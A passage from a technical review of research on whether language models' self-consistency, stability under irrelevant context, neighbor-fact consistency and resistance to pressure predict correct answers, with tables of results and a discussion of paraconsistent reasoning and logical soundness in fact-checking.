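| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal activity | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result in the first row follows almost by definition, because a self-consistent error is one where the samples don't vary. The values in that row can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers do vary. The P(True) row matters more here, because most consistency methods measure confidence in a similar way. P(True) is much worse at detecting errors the model repeats than errors that vary, so a solver would tend to give the repeated errors more weight.

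Like majority voting, this test repeats one question, so it doesn't measure logical consistency. Tan and colleagues did not ask the model about the consequences of its wrong answers, so it isn't known how many of the repeated errors would also pass a logical check. Any that would pass are the kind of shared error described in the opening calculation, and no repair based on the model's own beliefs can detect them.

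A second model can find many self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap is low partly because the larger model makes fewer errors. But even a 3-billion-parameter model helped check Qwen2.5-7B's answers, raising AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to as much as 0.845. With Qwen2.5-72B as the checker, the best combination used none of the answering model's internal activity. The classifiers used for this checking need labeled examples for training.

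When a model repeats an answer, that is still some evidence that the answer is true. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measures how much a model's repeated answers to a question agree with each other, and how this correlates with whether the most common answer is correct. The correlation was positive in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but it never exceeded 0.6. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement, 0.89, and the lowest correlation between agreement and correctness, 0.20. A smaller model reached at least 80% agreement on half of the GPQA questions, and its most common answer was wrong for half of those.

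The link between consistency and accuracy seems to depend a good deal on task difficulty. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports on four models that carried out each task several times as agents. A model counted as consistent on a task if it used at most two different sequences of actions across its runs. On 132 easy tasks, three of the four models were 7 to 17 points more accurate when they behaved consistently. On 36 hard tasks, the opposite was true for three of the four. The hard set is small, but a reversal is plausible because a model that doesn't know how to solve a problem can fail the same way every time.

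### Stability across contexts

Asking the identical question again is a weak test because nothing pushes the model toward a different answer. The test in *Is This Your Final Answer?* puts a sentence on the same topic, but with no bearing on the answer, in front of the question. For example, the question of which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 follows a remark that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. The researchers sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how far the two sets of answers differed. The score, called C3, is

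C3 = 1 − distance between the two distributions of answers

where the distance runs from 0 to 1. C3 does predict correctness. The next table gives AUROC averaged over 16 models, with two simpler measures for comparison.

| Questions | Agreement of repeated answers | Agreement across paraphrases | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| Long factual texts (FActScore) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
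| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Hard facts (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

C3 beat agreement among repeated answers on every set, by 1.5 to 8 points. The improvement in calibration on SimpleQA was much larger, with a calibration error of 17 points for C3 and 39 for agreement among repeated answers. C3 needs neither correct answers nor access to the model's probabilities.

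It did worst on the statistics questions, probably because models gave stable but wrong answers to some of them, which makes a high C3 score misleading. When the researchers in the same paper sorted the questions by average accuracy and average C3, they found a noticeable cluster of such questions in the statistics set. They call these questions "biased" and suspect that they reflect misconceptions many models share.

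By its definition, C3 also gives a high score to a model that splits its answers between two options in the same proportions with and without the added sentence. It doesn't test logical consistency, because the added sentences neither support nor contradict the answer. A model could hold two incompatible beliefs and get a high C3 score for both. The results support the idea that fragile answers are more often false, but they don't show that logical conflicts would identify the same answers.

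### Neighboring facts and resistance to pressure

The measure in *Illusions of Confidence?*, which appeared in January 2026, comes closer to logic because it uses questions about related facts. Some test what must be true of the person or thing in the answer, some test what follows from the answer, and some ask the model to tell it apart from similar ones. The score for a fact with m neighbors is

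p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where each p is the share of samples in which the model answered that question correctly. If the model always gets the target right and gets three neighbors right 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, the score is the cube root of 0.4, or 0.74. A single neighbor that the model never gets right makes the score zero.

The researchers collected 2,000 facts with about eight neighbors each. They tried to make four models abandon correct answers that the models had given in all 30 samples. In one test, other "agents" in the conversation gave a wrong answer or discussed a plausible wrong candidate. In the other, a text attributed to a source of some authority did the same. The table compares the 35% of facts that scored lowest with the 35% that scored highest. Before the models were pressured, accuracy was above 99% in every group.

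| Model | Peers, low score | Peers, high score | Source, low score | Source, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8 | 82.4 | 75.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 77.3 | 88.1 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71.4 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 88.2 |

A high score therefore predicts that the model will keep a correct answer under pressure. We can't tell from this experiment whether it also predicts correctness, because every answer tested was correct to begin with. A model with a coherent but false picture of someone's life would get most of the neighboring facts wrong and score near zero, even though its beliefs would contain no contradictions for a solver to repair. So despite its name, neighbor consistency measures how much the model knows about a topic more than whether its beliefs fit together.

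The protection was also incomplete. When all the peers gave Qwen3 the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 98% to 81% on high-scoring facts and from 97% to 62% on low-scoring ones. Accuracy on both groups was considerably better when one peer gave the right answer. Asking a model to reconsider its answer usually helped too, but having it reason step by step sometimes increased the loss of accuracy under peer pressure. For Qwen2.5 on low-scoring facts, the loss grew from 26% to 32%. Larger models had the same gap between high- and low-scoring facts as small ones.

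The researchers also tried to train this resistance into a model. Their method, Structure-Aware Training, starts with a model that has just learned a set of new facts. They freeze one copy, the "teacher", and ask it each question alone. A second copy, the "student", gets the same question after a passage of related or irrelevant text, and they train it to assign the same probabilities to the answers as the teacher. The table shows the results for 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had not known.

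| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under peer pressure | Accuracy under source pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Rewordings of the answer | 92.4 | 20.1 | 41.6 |
| Questions with supporting evidence | 85.4 | 31.0 | 35.7 |
| Structure-Aware Training | 93.0 | 58.1 | 63.0 |

The student was roughly 20 to 40 points more accurate under pressure than the model it started from, which had trained on rewordings. Its accuracy without pressure was almost the same, so it had become more resistant to pressure without any real gain in knowledge. The teacher's answers were mostly right because the researchers had supplied the right answers. The procedure does not distinguish true answers from false ones, and the researchers acknowledge that someone could use it to protect false information against correction.

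### How stable a belief is among other beliefs

In September 2026, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad's *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* introduced a measure that doesn't require correct answers about neighbors. It is based on an idea from philosophy that a belief is stable if it stays probable under any assumption one doesn't already reject. A model might be equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but if it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is less stable.

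The stability of a belief P is

γ(P) = share of the other statements x, among those the model does not reject, for which Pr(P | x) > t

Here t is the lowest probability at which the model counts as believing something. If Pr(P | x) stays above t for 176 of 200 such statements x, the stability of P is 0.88. To estimate Pr(P | x), the researchers give the model the sentence "Given x, P" and apply a trained classifier to its internal activity. They did this for 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

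Stability differs from confidence, since the probability a model assigned to a belief explained less than half of the variation in the belief's stability. The same beliefs tended to be unusually fragile in different models. Beliefs about where cities are had an average stability of 0.88 in the typical model, compared with 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The number of parameters had no consistent effect on stability.

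To see whether stability affects behavior, the researchers matched pairs of beliefs with similar probabilities and challenged the model on each belief three times in conversation. The model's confidence changed more on the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The effects were small, with a median difference of one to three percentage points of confidence per challenge, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations. The researchers counted changes in either direction, so a rise in confidence under challenge also counted.

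This is weak evidence that stability predicts resistance to pressure, and it doesn't show whether stable beliefs are more often true. Dies and colleagues point out that a false belief that withstands all counterevidence would be very stable. Most statements in the city experiment are also about different cities and have no logical connection to each other, so the measure may partly reflect how easily irrelevant text disturbs a belief, much as C3 does.

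They also tested logical coherence more directly, by checking whether the probabilities for P, for x and for "given x, P" could all be correct together. At most 0.21% of the pairs passed exactly in any combination of model and subject. But changing each probability by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points would have removed the typical violation. Making probabilities this close to coherent fully coherent requires only small adjustments, which limits how many errors a repair can correct.

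### Comparing whole models

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate among large models but less accurate among small ones. The correlation between accuracy and consistency across paraphrased questions was 0.79 for models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 for smaller models. A weak model can be consistent by making the same mistake on every version of a question, for example by always choosing the first option.

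Larger models are not reliably better at logical relations, which paraphrases don't test. In tests on three model families, *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) finds that larger models often did worse on transitivity (if A is related to B and B to C, then A to C) and on simple implications. On many individual examples, the models supported the logical rule less than a baseline with no information would. Since larger models generally know more facts, this suggests that a model can gain true beliefs while becoming less consistent.

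Most tests of consistency use questions with right answers, so a model that answers them all correctly will be consistent even without any special ability to keep its beliefs in line. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) removes this effect by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is acceptable. It tests whether a model's belief changes as the text it is reasoning through gets longer.

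They found that size alone did not improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did. The same training also increased the number of logical failures, a result they describe as seemingly contradictory. They explain that keeping a belief and appearing consistent on the surface are not necessarily linked. Repair methods therefore can't safely treat consistency as one ability. A model that keeps to its beliefs over a long argument may still get the logical relations between claims wrong, and methods that have a model judge its own inferences need it to do both correctly.

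This experiment shows that consistency can change for reasons unrelated to how many facts a model knows. It could not measure whether answers were true, because every option was acceptable.

### Leaving contradictions in place

If nothing shows which of two conflicting beliefs is true, it may be better to keep the conflict visible than to force a choice. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, take this approach. They ask a model two separate questions about a statement, whether it can verify it and whether it can refute it. There are four possible results:

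| Can verify | Can refute | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory, no verdict |
| No | No | Unknown, no verdict |

In one example, the model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whether one counts the people who already lived there.

Ordinary logic can't handle the third row, because in it anything follows from a contradiction. Allen and colleagues therefore use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction about one statement doesn't spread to unrelated ones. They prove that the logic remains sound and complete when the model's judgments are added, meaning it still derives all and only the conclusions that follow. The proof covers only the reasoning, so the judgments themselves can still be false.

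The experiment compared the two questions with the usual method of asking whether the answer is true or false. It used 400 question-and-answer pairs each from GPQA and SimpleQA, half of them with correct answers. "Large models" are Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and "small models" are cheaper versions from the same companies. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for true and false answers.

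| Test | Models | Macro-F1, one question | Macro-F1, two questions | Share given a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Large | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA | Small | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA | Large | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA | Small | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

Scores rose by about six points on average, but the two columns cover different pairs. The one-question method had to judge all of them, while the two-question method gave no verdict on 41% to 50%. On a balanced set, macro-F1 is close to accuracy. If the large models had tossed a coin for each SimpleQA pair without a verdict, they would have been right on about

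0.584 × 0.736 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 0.64

of all the pairs, compared with 0.66 for the single question. The other three rows also come out within two points of the single question. So skipping the hard cases is enough to explain the gain, just as the 84% in the opening calculation applies only to claims on which the judgments agree.

That is still useful where a wrong verdict is worse than no verdict, as in medicine. But the one-question judge in this comparison had to give a verdict every time. It might have done as well if it could have skipped its least confident answers. Asking two questions also used about twice as many tokens and took nearly three times as long.

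Some of the contradictions may also not reflect conflicting knowledge. The models answered "yes" to both questions for about 30% of the pairs. In a breakdown of SimpleQA by topic, the rate was 59% for the GPT models and 20% for the Claude models. Because the models were tested on the same facts, a gap that wide suggests that some of them tend to find whatever a prompt asks them to look for. If so, a solver that treated these answers as beliefs would be resolving conflicts that the questions created.

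The more distinctive use is drawing conclusions. The researchers gave their system 228 statements about medicines, from which it inferred 712 more. The model contradicted 92 of the statements, including inferences that certain opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. The system flagged these and kept reasoning about the rest. A MaxSAT solver would have dropped a belief or broken a rule in each case.

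### Sound conclusions that mislead

Another objection is that logic preserves truth, but truth may not be enough. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. In *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue that a fact-checker should not approve a claim merely because it is the conclusion of a sound argument, since people read more into a sentence than its logical content.

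Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs on France will rise by 10%. Each claim on the left follows logically from this fact, but readers tend to draw the unsupported conclusion on the right.

| Claim that passes the logical test | What readers tend to infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs will rise for France or for some other European countries. | They might rise for other countries. |
| If interest rates don't fall, tariffs on France will rise. | If interest rates do fall, the tariffs won't rise. |
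| It is possible that tariffs on France will rise. | It is possible that they won't. |

The first claim is sound because "A or B" is true whenever A is, so a system that translates claims into formal logic would accept it. Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list the conclusions that readers would probably draw from a claim, then checking each one against the verified facts. The claim's score would be the share of these conclusions that pass. They also argue against training models to conform strictly to formal logic, citing the work of Calanzone and colleagues as an example, because this could weaken a model's ability to predict what people will infer.

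The best reply is that a true statement can still mislead, and soundness tests only for truth. All the claims in the left column are true, so a method for judging whether statements are true makes no mistake in accepting them. The proposed remedy also relies on logic to check the readers' conclusions, so it adds a second test without replacing the first.

Chan and colleagues consider a version of this reply, in which a system keeps soundness and adds another requirement. They answer that such a system would reject inferences that people rightly accept. For example, people conclude from "the Fed might raise interest rates" that it might not, although this doesn't follow in formal logic. But Chan and colleagues' own proposal has the same problem. If the verified facts include "the Fed might raise interest rates" and someone repeats that sentence, the model would list "it might not" among the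 likely conclusions, the logical check would fail, and an accurate claim would lose points.

The paper contains no experiment, so it doesn't show how often real fact-checkers accept true but misleading claims of this kind. The objection applies most directly to systems that translate sentences into formulas, such as VERICOT. It applies less to methods that use an NLI model, because the people who label these models' training data usually go by what a reader would conclude. As a result, these methods are less likely to approve the tariff claims, but they also repair some "contradictions" between statements that could both be true.
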